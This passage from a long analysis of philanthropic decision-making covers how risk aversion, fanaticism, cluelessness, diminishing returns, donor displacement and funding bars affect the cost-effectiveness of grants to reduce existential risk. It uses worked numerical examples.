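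The calculation counts any reduction in risk as a benefit of the grant. A stricter donor might count only extinctions prevented or caused. Since a 10-basis-point change in risk changes the outcome in one case out of 1,000, the grant has a one-in-50,000 chance of preventing extinction and a one-in-100,000 chance of causing it. An exponent of 1.06 then makes the score negative. Duffy reached a similar result with her figures. On this stricter view, a donor who would need at least a 3% chance in the gamble for 1,000 lives should reject all the existential-risk projects she modelled.

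Projects with a higher chance of success withstand this kind of aversion much better. In the common-sense case, projects with a 90% chance of affecting the risk and a 90% chance that the effect is good generally withstood slight aversion, whereas those with a 45% chance that any effect would be harmful became worse than doing nothing. This aversion can also lower the value of projects unrelated to existential risk. It at least halved the relative value of a campaign for road-safety laws that had about a 24% chance of success.

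A strong dislike of making no difference can lead a donor to choose a worse option. Suppose a fair coin decides whether 100 people will be rescued anyway or nobody will. Grant A rescues 100 more people in either case. Grant B rescues nobody extra if the 100 are already safe, and 210 people if they are not. The total rescued is equally likely to be 200 or 100 with A, and 210 or 100 with B, so B is better for the people in danger. A donor with this attitude will still choose A. Someone can defend this choice by saying that it matters to be the cause of a good outcome, but this concerns the donor's role rather than the number of people rescued.

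Suppose three equally credible advisers put the chance of harm at 0%, 0.5% and 2.5%. The average is still 1%, so the disagreement doesn't change a risk-neutral donor's decision. The three estimates imply reductions of 0.2, 0.15 and −0.05 basis points. A donor who is averse to ambiguity, meaning unknown probabilities, gives extra weight to the worst of these. If that weight is more than about 78% of the total, the donor will refuse the grant.

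Ambiguity aversion most reduces the value of projects when it is unclear whether they will help or harm. Duffy found that strong ambiguity aversion made the riskier existential-risk projects she considered worse than doing nothing, while projects that were likely to work and unlikely to backfire kept most of their value. *How should risk and ambiguity affect our charitable giving* argues that aversion to either risk or ambiguity can be a good reason to split donations among several charities, which a risk-neutral donor with a small budget has no reason to do.

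### The upside-skeptical rule

Another approach is to give less weight to the most favorable results of a simulation. Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works* describes such a rule, one of several options in its 2026 tool for donors. The rule sorts a grant's simulated outcomes from worst to best and gives full weight to everything up to the 97.5th percentile. From there to the 99.9th percentile, an outcome at percentile $p$ gets the weight

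$$w(p)=e^{-\frac{\ln 100}{1.5}(p-97.5)}$$

The weight is 1% at the 99th percentile and zero from the 99.9th percentile on. The weighted sum is then divided by the average weight, which is about 0.98.

In the invented grant, the harmful outcomes are in the first percentile, the successes are in the top two, and everything between is zero. The harm keeps its full weight, so it still counts as a 1% chance. The successes start at the 98th percentile, where the weight is already down to 22%, and adding up their weights leaves the equivalent of a 0.07% chance. The score is

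$$\frac{0.0007\times10-0.01\times10}{0.98}\approx-0.095\text{ basis points}$$

The rule turns a gain of 0.1 basis points into a loss of almost the same size. The spending would break even only if a backfire were no more than 7% as large as a success. Several real funds that work on catastrophic risks also get negative scores under this rule.

The result depends on where the weights begin to fall. If they started falling at the 99th percentile, at the same rate and with the same cutoff, the successes would count as a 1.3% chance and the grant's score would be positive. The score changes sign when the starting point is at about the 98.7th percentile. Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* acknowledges that the threshold is a judgment call and that another choice would have produced different results. A smooth decline avoids a sudden jump between outcomes that count and outcomes that don't, but no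 principle determines where the decline should start.

The rule is also one-sided. If it reduced the weight of the worst 2.5% of outcomes in the same way, the invented grant would score about +0.007 basis points, which is no longer negative but is a small fraction of its expected value. Whether a one-sided rule makes sense depends on its purpose. A donor who minds causing harm more than missing a chance to do good has a reason to use one. But Rethink Priorities now describes these profiles as a measure of distrust in the most extreme simulations, which it treats separately from attitudes to risk. Extreme results often come from badly chosen input ranges, which can exaggerate harms as easily as benefits.

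The rule also penalizes a low chance of success more than a poor ratio of success to harm. If a grant had a 20% chance of helping and a 10% chance of harming, the rule would value it at about 80% of its expected value, even though it would still be twice as likely to help as to harm.

### The charge of fanaticism

Philosophers also object more generally that, when the stakes are large enough, expected value favors options that will almost certainly fail. *In Defence of Moderation* (Barrett 2024) compares saving 1,000 lives for certain with funding research that has a 10<sup>−18</sup> chance of producing 10<sup>27</sup> happy lives. The research has a much higher expected value, a billion lives. A decision theory is called *fanatical* if, for any certain benefit and any probability above zero, however small, there is some finite prize large enough that a gamble with that probability of winning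 it is better than the certain benefit.

A fanatical donor seems open to exploitation. Rethink Priorities' *Causes and uncertainty* gives the example of a stranger who claims magical powers and promises an astronomical reward tomorrow for your wallet today. However unlikely you find the story, the stranger can promise a reward large enough to outweigh your doubt. There is also a theoretical problem. Suppose someone flips a coin until it lands heads, producing two lives if this happens on the first flip, four on the second, eight on the third, and so on. Each possible result adds one life to the expected value, so the total is infinite. A fanatic would therefore trade any finite number of lives for this gamble, even though every possible result is finite.

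Ordinary people don't seem to set priorities by expected value. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) found that the median American in one survey put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, but thought it would have to be 30% before preventing extinction should be society's top priority. In an experiment with 568 people, 10 to 15 minutes of training in expected value didn't change how they prioritized preventing extinction. This suggests that the public's disagreement with expected-value reasoning isn't just due to unfamiliarity with the arithmetic, though it doesn't show that the public is right, and a 5% risk isn't a tiny probability.

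The obvious ways to avoid fanaticism have costs of their own:

- *Put a limit on how much any outcome can count.* If the world already contains enough good to be near the limit, further gains hardly matter. Barrett points out that a donor could then prefer saving 1,000 lives for certain to a 90% chance of producing 10<sup>27</sup>.
- *Ignore unlikely outcomes.* Any outcome becomes unlikely if one describes it in enough detail. Extinction on a particular Tuesday has a tiny probability, and so does extinction on every other day.
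- *Ignore the best and worst tails.* This avoids the problem of description, but it may not affect existential-risk grants at all. If humanity has a 90% chance of surviving, survival isn't in the tail, and a rule that cuts off 1% at each end still counts a reduction in extinction risk from 10% to 9.999% in full.
- *Ignore small chances of making a difference.* This is the version that Barrett finds most attractive, and it does exclude the invented grant if the cutoff is above one in 50,000. But suppose 100 funders each consider such a grant. Together they have about a one-in-500 chance of preventing extinction. With a cutoff of one in 1,000, each of them should ignore that chance, while a single funder paying for all 100 grants should take it into account.

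Another argument applies to anyone who always prefers a modest certain benefit to a sufficiently small change in the risk of extinction. Suppose they would always accept a one-in-a-million increase in the risk to make one person's year much better. If they start with no risk and make this trade a million times, a million people have a much better year and then humanity dies out for certain. They considered each trade an improvement, but almost nobody would prefer the end result to the starting point.

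Arguments of this kind lead some philosophers, such as Wilkinson (2020) in *In defence of fanaticism*, to accept the fanatical conclusion. Barrett notes Wilkinson's warning that people have poor intuitions about small probabilities, but replies that some of the arguments for fanaticism apply only to particular moderate rules and that the rest create nearly identical problems for fanatics. Tarsney (2026), in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, takes the middle position that rationality permits a range of attitudes to extreme risks and excludes only the most comprehensive forms of fanaticism and of its opposite.

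If a donor is unsure which rule is right, the allocation depends on how they combine the rules. In one example from Rethink Priorities, a donor gives 80% credence to the upside-skeptical rule and 20% to ordinary expected value. If the donor splits a $10 million budget in proportion to those credences, they allocate $8 million by the upside-skeptical rule. Averaging the scores instead leads back to fanaticism, even for a donor who mostly rejects it, because the far-future scores under ordinary expected value are so large that they determine where all $10 million goes.

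### Whether the probabilities are really tiny

Defenders of existential-risk spending can also reply that the charge is misplaced. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the philosophers Greaves and MacAskill's case for giving priority to the far future illustrates the charge with $1 billion spent on AI alignment for a one-in-100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. At the rate of the invented grant, $1 billion would reduce the risk by one in 10,000. One in 10,000 is a small probability, but it is far larger than 10<sup>−18</sup>, and people buy smoke alarms and insurance against dangers that are roughly as likely.

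The probabilities are larger still for a society. A donor who gives $10,000 toward the invented grant reduces the risk of extinction by about one in a billion. If a government or a group of donors paid $10 billion for 100 independent grants like it, at least one would have a 95% chance of having some effect. The set as a whole would have about a 60% chance of lowering the risk and about an 18% chance of raising it. The upside-skeptical rule would reject all 100 grants if applied to each separately, but would keep about 90% of their expected value if applied to the whole set.

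This answers much of the worry about wasting money, but the whole set still reduces the risk of extinction by only one in 1,000 in expectation, so even the society that pays for it will most likely see no difference. The argument also depends on the grants being independent. If they all rest on the same mistaken theory of what makes AI safe, they could all backfire, and funding more of them would then increase the harm.

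The reply also depends on what other people do. A small donor can reasonably think of $10,000 as part of a large shared effort if that effort exists. If nobody else contributes, the donor has only a one-in-a-billion chance of making a difference. Someone who rejects all chances of that size should probably also stop voting to influence national elections, since one vote rarely has much chance of deciding them.

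A donor who rejects every argument that depends on 10<sup>16</sup> future lives still has to decide whether to gamble on a very small chance of success. A one-in-a-billion chance of saving the 8.2 billion people now alive is worth about eight lives in expectation, while $10,000 given to the best traditional charities saves about three.

### Cluelessness

All these rules assume that the donor can say how likely each outcome is. *Cluelessness* is the view that we often can't do this for long-run effects, and that any guess about whether they are good or bad overall would be arbitrary. Saving a child from malaria changes who is born in later generations, how large the economy is and how many animals people farm. Preventing a war changes which governments control powerful technologies a century later. These effects may be far larger than the intended ones, and there are serious reasons to expect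 some to be good and others bad.

Being clueless about a grant's long-run effects is different from having a low estimate of their value. Suppose those effects will be worth either plus or minus a million units. A donor who thinks the two are equally likely has an estimate of zero, so a certain near-term benefit of 1,000 units is enough to make the grant worthwhile. A clueless donor might instead find any probability of a good effect from 40% to 60% equally defensible, which puts the expected long-run value anywhere from −200,000 to 200,000. Adding the 1,000 units moves the range to between −199,000 and 201,000, so the donor still can't say whether the grant does more good than harm in expectation.

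Cluelessness also differs from ambiguity aversion. If this donor were averse to ambiguity, they would give extra weight to the −199,000 and decline, but cluelessness by itself gives them no reason to accept or decline. It differs too from the wash-out and Bayesian discounts discussed earlier, which shrink a long-run effect without making its sign uncertain.

Rethink Priorities' current model lets users set a cluelessness factor between 0 and 1 for each of six future periods. A factor of 0 leaves the period out. An intermediate factor shrinks the estimate without changing its sign, which can matter little when the original estimate is enormous. If a grant is estimated to create 10<sup>32</sup> life-years after the year 2500, a factor of one in a million still leaves 10<sup>26</sup>, so a donor who is really clueless about that period has to set the factor to 0.

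According to the Global Priorities Institute, Greaves and MacAskill consider five versions of the cluelessness objection in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021) and conclude that none undermines their argument. The easiest to answer is the worry about random side effects, such as a delayed bus changing which children are conceived. We usually have no reason to expect such effects to be good rather than bad, so they cancel out in expectation. The harder versions involve cases where we have specific reasons to expect both good and bad effects, or considerations that nobody has thought of yet.

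Preventing extinction has one advantage here, because its most important long-run effect is that people continue to exist. This is a reason to think the overall effect is good, provided we are confident that those people will have good lives and won't cause greater suffering to others. Anyone who doubts either point still can't tell whether the effect is good or bad.

Cluelessness doesn't favor bed nets over existential-risk work, because bed nets have unpredictable long-run effects too. A donor who sets aside the distant future has to do so for both and compare their near-term effects. For the invented grant, the near-term benefit is 82,000 present lives at $1,220 each if the chance of harm is 1%. If the donor knows only that this chance is between 0.5% and 3%, even the near-term effect could be good or bad on balance.

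## Diminishing returns, other funders and funding bars

Donors deciding where to give next need to know the *marginal* cost-effectiveness, the good done by the next dollar. Many estimates instead give the average, the total good divided by the total spending. The average is usually higher because funders pay for the best opportunities first, leaving less effective ones for new donations.

With risky early-stage grants, the gap can be very large. EA Funds, which launched a fund for new AI safety projects in August 2026, expects most of its grants to achieve little or nothing and an occasional big success to make up for the rest. One such success can raise a fund's average for years, but a new donor can't fund it again.

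### How fast the next dollar loses value

Suppose that returns are logarithmic, as they may be for research of unknown difficulty, so that each doubling of total spending removes the same number of basis points, $k$. If a field has already spent $S$ dollars, further risk reduction costs

$$\frac{S\ln 2}{k}\text{ dollars per basis point}$$

The table shows an invented field in which the first $100 million removes three basis points and each doubling removes two more.

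| Total spent | Basis points removed | Average price per basis point | Price at the margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $100 million | 3 | $33 million | $35 million |
| $200 million | 5 | $40 million | $69 million |
| $400 million | 7 | $57 million | $139 million |
| $800 million | 9 | $89 million | $277 million |
| $1.6 billion | 11 | $145 million | $555 million |
| $3.2 billion | 13 | $246 million | $1.1 billion |

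Each doubling of total spending halves the risk reduction from the next dollar, but the average reduction per dollar falls more slowly because it includes the cheap early work. A donor willing to pay $500 million per basis point of risk reduction should stop when total spending reaches about $1.4 billion. If the donor uses the average cost instead, they will continue until about $7.8 billion, when further risk reduction costs $2.7 billion per basis point.

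Real fields don't follow the curve exactly. Returns can rise at first, while new organizations hire staff and learn what works, and a small project may need its whole budget before it can do anything. But the general pattern also appears in global health, where charities buy mosquito nets before malaria vaccines. Delo's *Tehnološka podjetja napovedujejo največji val vlaganj v dobrodelnost*, a Slovenian newspaper report on the new AI fortunes, puts the marginal cost of saving a child's life at about $5,000 and says it could rise to $15,000 or more in the coming years. Alexander Berger, the head of Coefficient Giving, considers such a rise good news, presumably because it would mean that donors had already funded the cheaper ways of saving lives.

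### When one gift frees another donor's money

Even a correct marginal estimate for a charity can be wrong for a donor, because other funders react. In Giving What We Can's *Longview Philanthropy*, a page about Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund, the nonprofit tells donors that major funders will often respond to the fund's grants by giving less to the same organizations. Those funders can then spend the money elsewhere. This is *displacement*, and it changes the effect of a gift to

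$$(1-d)\,v_c+d\,v_f$$

Here $d$ is the share of the gift that displaces other money, $v_c$ is how much good an extra dollar does at the charity, and $v_f$ is how much good the other funder does with a freed dollar.

Suppose a donor gives $10,000 to a charity that reduces existential risk by 5 basis points per $1 billion, and a large funder responds by cutting its own grant by $8,000. If the funder moves that money to its next-best project, which reduces risk by 1 basis point per $1 billion, the donor's gift reduces risk by 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8 basis points per $1 billion, a little over a third of what the donor expected. If the funder spends the $8,000 on animal welfare instead, the gift reduces risk by only 1 basis point per $1 billion, and $8,000 of it has in effect gone to animal welfare. Whether the donor is worse off in that case depends on how much they value animal welfare.

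If a donation fully displaces money another funder would have given, its impact depends only on how that funder uses the money instead, and the charity's own cost-effectiveness doesn't matter. A small donor in a field with one dominant funder therefore needs to know how cost-effective that funder's marginal grant is.

A displaced dollar can still do some good at the charity that receives it. In 2024, over half of the Emerging Challenges Fund's money went to civil society groups helping to draft the code of practice for the European Union's AI law. Longview thought these groups needed a variety of funders to remain credibly independent of any single interest group. Replacing part of a large grant with many small gifts could help them even if their budgets didn't grow.

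Funders can also cause the opposite problem by each waiting for another to pay. In *Evaluation report*, a review of the Emerging Challenges Fund for Giving What We Can, Townsend (2023) describes a grant whose size Longview calculated specifically to avoid this. According to *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, a new funding platform, Lightcone Commons, has a fixed rule that funders who want to support the same project split its cost in proportion to how much each is giving away.

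Suppose two funders with $15 million and $5 million both want to support a $400,000 project. If they split the cost in proportion to their budgets, they pay $300,000 and $100,000. If a third funder joins with $1 million, it pays about $19,000 and the other two together pay that much less. The project gets nothing extra, and the freed $19,000 goes to projects further down the other funders' lists. Splitting costs this way makes displacement predictable and fair, but doesn't prevent it.

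Matching can increase how much a gift adds to total giving. Olson (2026) reports in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* that Anthropic matched donations by early employees at three to one. A $1 gift then adds $4 if the company would otherwise have kept its $3. If it would have given the $3 to charity later, the match only changes when the money arrives and who gets it.

### What people say a basis point should cost

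A *funding bar* is the lowest cost-effectiveness at which a funder will still make a grant. For existential risk, people often state it as the most they would pay to reduce the risk by one basis point. A funding bar differs from a forecast of what a program will achieve and from a *revealed preference*, which is the price implied by what a funder has chosen to support.

The best-known bar comes from Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy. In the interview *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), she estimated "roughly $200 trillion per world saved", or $20 billion per basis point. Open Philanthropy wanted to know whether it would run out of worthwhile projects if it spent all its money on protecting the long-term future. Cotra's team looked at research that would speed up the response to new pathogens, because it seemed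 robust and could absorb a lot of money.

The $20 billion is therefore a deliberately conservative bar. If pathogen research can absorb billions at that price, a funder never has to accept a higher one. But the funder can't tell from this figure which grants to reject, since better projects might use up the whole budget. Cotra thought work on AI risk was more cost-effective than pathogen research.

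In November 2021, the researcher Linch Zhang asked members of the effective altruism movement how much they would pay to remove one basis point of existential risk. His own tentative answer had several levels:

- At about $100 million, he would fund the work if the estimate was likely to survive further scrutiny.
- At about $300 million, he would lean toward funding it if it couldn't wait.
- At about $1 billion, he would lean against funding it for now, but would pay for research and small trials.
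- Far above $10 billion, he would reject it, with some exceptions.

Zhang's $100 million is a bar, and he derived it partly from a revealed preference. He worked backward from a project that people had once thought too expensive but later thought worth funding. He then allowed for his own likely optimism about the project and for the money he expected the movement to have. In September 2022, he called the numbers off-the-cuff and said he saw more reasons to raise the price than to lower it. He also worried that others would rely on his numbers and then cite one another as though they had separate evidence.

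The replies used several methods. A grantmaker gave an intuitive estimate of about $1 billion but conceded that some current grants were much better. Another person guessed that well-chosen projects could remove a basis point of risk for $50 million, then halved that figure because he wouldn't take $50 million away from existing organizations to achieve that reduction.

One respondent guessed that existential risk over the next century would be 10% with all of the movement's roughly $50 billion, 10.13% if $2 billion disappeared and 17% if all of it did. By these guesses, the last $2 billion reduces the risk by 13 basis points, at $154 million per basis point, and the whole $50 billion reduces it by 700, at an average of $71 million. The average cost is therefore less than half the marginal cost.

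The next table converts the prices into dollars per present life saved, using 820,000 lives per basis point. It includes the $125 billion from Millett and Snyder-Beattie's most favorable case for better health systems.

| Source | Price per basis point | What kind of number | Dollars per present life saved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reply, after halving | $25 million | Forecast, revised by imagining a trade | $30 |
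| Zhang, 2021 | $100 million | Bar, partly from a revealed preference | $122 |
| Reply about losing $2 billion | $154 million | Forecast | $188 |
| Grantmaker's reply | $1 billion | Bar | $1,220 |
| Cotra, 2021 | $20 billion | Conservative bar | $24,400 |
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie, best case | $125 billion | Forecast from an assumed effect | $152,000 |

The conversion assumes that all the risk removed is a risk of extinction in the near future. Zhang's definition also included any outcome that destroys at least half of the value humanity could otherwise achieve. Some of the reductions in risk that he counted would therefore save nobody alive today.

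If only present people count, existential-risk spending matches Newberry's $3,500 per life for the best traditional charities at about $2.9 billion per basis point of risk reduction. Zhang's estimate of $100 million per basis point is well below this threshold, but at Cotra's $20 billion, saving a life costs seven times as much as it does through the charities. The case for spending at Cotra's figure therefore depends on counting future people, but not on astronomical numbers of them. Even at Thorstad's constant 20% risk per century, a stable population of 10 billion has about 40 billion expected future lives. Counting these lowers the cost per life at Cotra's figure to about $4,100.

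Diminishing returns can't easily explain the 200-fold gap between Zhang's and Cotra's estimates. With logarithmic returns, the price of reducing risk rises 200-fold only if total spending does. If the field had spent $500 million when Zhang wrote, its total spending would have to reach $100 billion. That is nearly five times the roughly $21 billion that Tuna and Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main donors, had left in late 2025, according to Forbes India. Most of the gap probably comes from Cotra's deliberate caution and her choice of a project that could absorb a lot of money.

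A basis point can be *worth* far more than any of these prices, as with the earlier willingness-to-pay figures. One reply to Zhang valued a year of life at $10,000, assumed a population of 10 billion and discounted the future at 3% a year, which makes a basis point worth $333 billion. With a discount rate of 0.01%, it is worth $100 trillion.

### What funders disclose

Inferring a funder's bar from its grants requires knowing how much risk it expected each grant to remove. For example, Coefficient Giving's $36 million grant to Redwood Research would meet Zhang's bar if it removed 0.36 basis points of existential risk, and Cotra's if it removed 0.0018 basis points.

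*Should Open Philanthropy build detailed quantitative models which estimate global catastrophic risk?* (2024) counted $828 million in Open Philanthropy grants to reduce global catastrophic risks, but found no detailed quantitative model of those risks among its publications. A reader suggested Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI as an example, but the report's probabilities are direct guesses rather than the output of a model. Open Philanthropy may well have private models, and it has good reason not to publish some details about biological weapons.

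When Townsend examined Longview, it had no fixed funding bar and no standard metric for a grant's benefit. Its staff informally ranked the available grants and funded those at the top, after considering whether to save the money or pass the opportunity to another funder. Longview argued that it makes few enough grants to compare them directly, and that updating a numerical bar would take time away from finding and checking grants. Townsend found this reasonable, but it means that a donor can't compare Longview's last grant with another funder's.

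The Long-Term Future Fund did use a metric and a defined bar, but it recorded its reasoning less thoroughly. In *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* (2023), Giving What We Can asked the fund to improve the quantity, diversity and quality of these records and to answer applicants faster. It attributed both problems mainly to a surge in applications that the fund's staff struggled to handle.

Giving What We Can recommended both the Long-Term Future Fund and Longview's fund, because their processes seemed good and it knew of no clearly better option for donors. It couldn't say which would make better use of an extra dollar, so it split its own Risks and Resilience Fund equally between them. But it thought money given to the Long-Term Future Fund was more likely to reach projects that nobody else would support, while money given to Longview's fund was more likely to replace money that other funders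 would have given.

These recommendations are weak evidence about cost-effectiveness. Giving What We Can spent about 10 researcher-days on each organization, including planning and discussion. It had also started the Emerging Challenges Fund and written the fund's public reports. It saw only one case in which Longview had thoroughly investigated a grant and then turned it down, and an evaluator can't tell where a funder's bar is without seeing more rejections.

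Longview also made forecasts for some grants, but generally checked them only when considering a renewal. Townsend was able to compare the forecasts for one older grant with public information, and found that the organization had done at least as well as predicted. This comparison tests whether Longview can predict a group's progress, but it doesn't measure how much the group reduces risk.

Both funds are now closing. Giving What We Can approached eight possible replacements and found only one ready for an evaluation, Longview's Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund (*Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*, 2026). It expects to evaluate others in early 2027, including the Transformative AI Fund, which EA Funds launched to replace the Long-Term Future Fund. EA Funds promises quarterly reports on what the new fund supports and why. Until Giving What We Can completes some of these evaluations, it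 has no evaluated fund in this field to recommend to new donors.

### How new money changes the margin

Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026 valued the company at $1.5 trillion. At that price, its co-founders' pledge to give away 80% of their shares is worth $112 billion, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). The company's own 5% pledge is worth another $75 billion. Olson puts the OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI at about $130 billion. Nan Ransohoff, an executive at the payments company Stripe, estimates that AI wealth could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year in intended giving.

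Nobody knows how much of this will go to reducing existential risk. Anthropic has suggested its fund might address AI's effects on jobs, and says much of its safety research will continue inside the company. Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. But if 5% of Ransohoff's lower figure went to AI safety, that would add about $1.85 billion a year, slightly more than the main donors together expected to give in 2026.

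Some donors conclude that they should give now. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* describes an argument by Jeff Kaufman, who works on pathogen detection. He reasoned that if a lot of money will reach the charities you care about next year, your dollars are worth more this year.

Logarithmic returns alone don't make earlier donations more valuable. If total spending on a field will reach $16 billion before the danger arrives, a dollar given today and a dollar given in three years each add one dollar to that total, so they do the same good under this model. Today's donor pays for a cheap project that later donors would have funded, and the later donors fund the next project instead.

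Giving early is better only if waiting has a disadvantage of its own. A project may be impossible later, or its results may be more useful sooner. EA Funds emphasizes another disadvantage of waiting, which is that large donors can give only to organizations that already exist. A first grant of $25,000 often determines whether someone tries out an idea, and many large funders don't make grants that small.

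Suppose that one in 50 such grants produces an organization that can later spend $5 million well. Fifty grants cost $1.25 million. If the $5 million would otherwise have gone to work half as good, the new organization adds the equivalent of $2.5 million of good work, so the early money does twice as much as the same amount given later. If only one grant in 200 succeeds, the early money does half as much as the same amount given later.

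EA Funds is raising money for this kind of grant, so it has an interest in the argument. But Coefficient Giving has acted on similar reasoning in global health. It raised its 2026 commitment to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion, a one-time increase meant partly to create opportunities for later donors.

More money helps only if someone can spend it well. Coefficient Giving's staff see a shortage of grantmakers. The outgoing manager who announced the Long-Term Future Fund's closure thinks the larger problem is noticing important ideas that others have overlooked, which full-time grantmakers may be badly placed to do. If that is right, hiring more people to read applications won't stop the cost of reducing existential risk by a basis point from rising.

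For a small donor, the new money lowers the value of gifts that displace other funding. If large funders come to accept $400 million per basis point instead of $100 million, a gift that fully displaces their funding reduces risk by only a quarter as much. The value of a gift falls much less if it goes to a promising project that is too small or too unusual for those funders.

Global health, the benchmark for comparison, may also become less cost-effective. If the cost of saving a child's life rises from $5,000 to $15,000, the break-even cost of reducing existential risk by one basis point, counting only present people, rises from $4.1 billion to $12.3 billion. Existential-risk grants could then become up to three times less cost-effective and still compare as well with global health as they do now.

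## One program estimated conservatively and optimistically

A funder who knows what it will pay per basis point of risk reduction still has to estimate how many basis points a program will remove. Two careful people can reach estimates hundreds of times apart for the same program. The example here is an invented $1 billion program to reduce the risk of extinction this century, and all its inputs are illustrative.

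| | Conservative | Optimistic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline risk | 1% | 10% |
| Relative reduction if the program helps | 0.1% | 1% |
| Absolute reduction if it helps | 0.1 basis points | 10 basis points |
| Chance that it does equal harm instead | 40% | 10% |
| Net reduction | 0.02 basis points | 8 basis points |
| Present lives saved in expectation | 16,400 | 6.56 million |
| Cost per present life saved | $61,000 | $152 |

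The net reduction is the absolute reduction multiplied by 0.2 (0.6 − 0.4) in the conservative case and by 0.8 (0.9 − 0.1) in the optimistic case.

Using commonly assumed risk reductions, the forecaster Eli Lifland, whom Laura Duffy cites in the common-sense case she wrote for Rethink Priorities, estimated that saving a present life costs $125 to $1,250. The optimistic estimate is near the low end of his range, and the conservative one is about 50 times the high end.

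Even so, the conservative estimate would justify government funding. On that estimate, the program saves about 660 American lives in expectation, worth $6.6 billion at the $10 million per life that, according to Gilson, US agencies generally use. A donor who counts only present people would do better to fund bed nets, which save a life for about $5,000, according to the 2021 GiveWell estimate that Thorstad cites.

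### Where the 400-fold gap comes from

The next table changes one input at a time, starting from each end.

| Input changed | Conservative estimate, with this input optimistic | Optimistic estimate, with this input conservative | Factor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline risk | 0.2 basis points, $6,100 per life | 0.8 basis points, $1,520 per life | 10 |
| Relative reduction | 0.2 basis points, $6,100 per life | 0.8 basis points, $1,520 per life | 10 |
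| Chance of harm | 0.08 basis points, $15,200 per life | 2 basis points, $610 per life | 4 |

The factors multiply to 400. On a logarithmic scale, the baseline and the relative reduction each account for 38% of the gap, and the chance of harm accounts for 23%. Each factor's share of the difference in basis points would be meaningless, because it depends on the order in which the factors are changed. Raising the baseline from 1% to 10% adds 0.18 basis points if it's the first change and 7.2 if it's the last.

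For a donor who counts only present people, the program is more cost-effective than bed nets if at least two of the three inputs take their optimistic values, and less cost-effective otherwise. Once the donor has settled on two optimistic or two conservative values, the third input doesn't change which option is better.

The chance of harm has the smallest factor only because its range stops at 40%. At 49%, the net effect is a tenth of what it is at 40%, and above 50% the program does more harm than good. Clatterbuck points out that how much this matters depends on the size of the effect. A program that removes 10 basis points of risk when it helps can match bed nets with a chance of harm of almost 49%. If it removes one basis point, the limit is about 38%. If it removes only 0.1 basis points, it can't match them even with no chance of harm.

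### Adding future generations

Suppose that after this century the risk settles at a constant rate $r$ per century, as it would after a time of perils, and that each later century adds as many lives as there are people today. The simple model's formula then gives humanity an expected $(1-r)/r$ further centuries, or about $1/r$ when $r$ is small.

| Later risk per century | Expected further centuries | Cost per life, conservative | Cost per life, optimistic |
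| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Future people not counted | – | $61,000 | $152 |
| 20% | 4 | $12,200 | $30 |
| 1% | 100 | $604 | $1.51 |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | $6.10 | $0.015 |

Lowering the later risk from 1% to 0.01% makes either estimate about 100 times as favorable. This effect is larger than that of any one of the other three inputs, but smaller than their combined effect. Lowering the risk from 20% to 0.01% makes either estimate 2,000 times as favorable, which is five times the original gap between the conservative and optimistic estimates. Someone who takes the conservative view of the program but expects a very safe future therefore estimates a cost of $6.10 per life, while someone who takes the optimistic view but expects constant danger estimates $30.

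An estimator who is unsure of the later rate should average the number of centuries, not the rates. If 1% and 0.01% are equally likely, the expected number of further centuries is about 5,050. Using the average of the two rates, 0.505%, would give only 198.

Counting future lives also makes it unclear which baseline is conservative. If this century's risk continues forever, the baseline makes no difference, as in the simple model. The conservative estimate with a constant 1% risk is then $610 per life and the optimistic one with a constant 10% risk is $15, so the gap shrinks from 400-fold to 40-fold. Thorstad makes a related criticism of Millett and Snyder-Beattie's biosecurity estimate, which multiplies separate figures for the risk and the length of the future. He thinks the two have to be modeled together because riskier futures are shorter.

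### Why cautious inputs compound

Estimators often choose a cautious value for every input so nobody can accuse them of exaggerating, but which value is cautious depends on the decision. The US National Academies define a conservative risk estimate as one the assessor thinks is more likely to be too high than too low. By that definition, the 10% baseline is the conservative one. It is cautious for a regulator deciding whether to allow a technology, but optimistic for a donor deciding whether to pay for protection against it.

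*A Note on Compounded Conservatism* (Bogen 1994) describes how caution compounds in risk assessments that multiply independent inputs. If an analyst sets every input at a high percentile, the product falls at an even higher percentile. Where low values are the cautious choice, the product falls at an even lower percentile than the inputs, because several independent quantities are unlikely to all be low at once.

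Suppose that $n$ independent inputs are equally uncertain and that their logarithms follow a bell curve. If each input is at percentile $p$ of its range, the product is at percentile

$$p'=\Phi\left(\sqrt{n}\,\Phi^{-1}(p)\right)$$

where $\Phi$ converts a distance from the middle of a standard bell curve into a percentile. If every input is at the 10th percentile, the product of two is at the 3.5th, the product of three at the 1.3rd and the product of five at the 0.2nd. Hopeful inputs compound in the same way, so three at the 90th percentile give a result at the 98.7th.

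For the invented program, treat the conservative and optimistic values of each input as its 10th and 90th percentiles. The middle 80% of results then run from 0.07 to 2.3 basis points, or from about $17,900 to $520 per present life. That is a 34-fold range instead of a 400-fold one. The conservative estimate is at about the 1.5th percentile and the optimistic one at the 98.5th. (This leaves out the possibility that the program is harmful on balance, because a curve of this kind never reaches zero.)

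Each extra input widens the gap further. Both estimators assume the program is certain to have some effect. If the conservative estimator instead puts that probability at 20% and the optimistic one at 90%, the two values Duffy used, the gap grows from 400-fold to 1,800-fold.

Cullen (1994), in *Measures of Compounding Conservatism in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, found the effect of compounding dramatic in some assessments and much less notable in others. The effect is small when one input is far more uncertain than the rest. For example, if one of three inputs has ten times the spread of the others on a logarithmic scale, setting all three at the 10th percentile puts the product at about the 6th percentile.

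How unusual the conservative estimate is also depends on how the inputs are correlated. If they tend to be low together, a set of low values is less unusual. But the baseline risk and the relative reduction may well move in opposite directions, because the risk could be low when the problem is easy to solve. With a correlation of −0.5 between their logarithms, the conservative estimate falls from the 1.5th percentile to about the 0.2nd.

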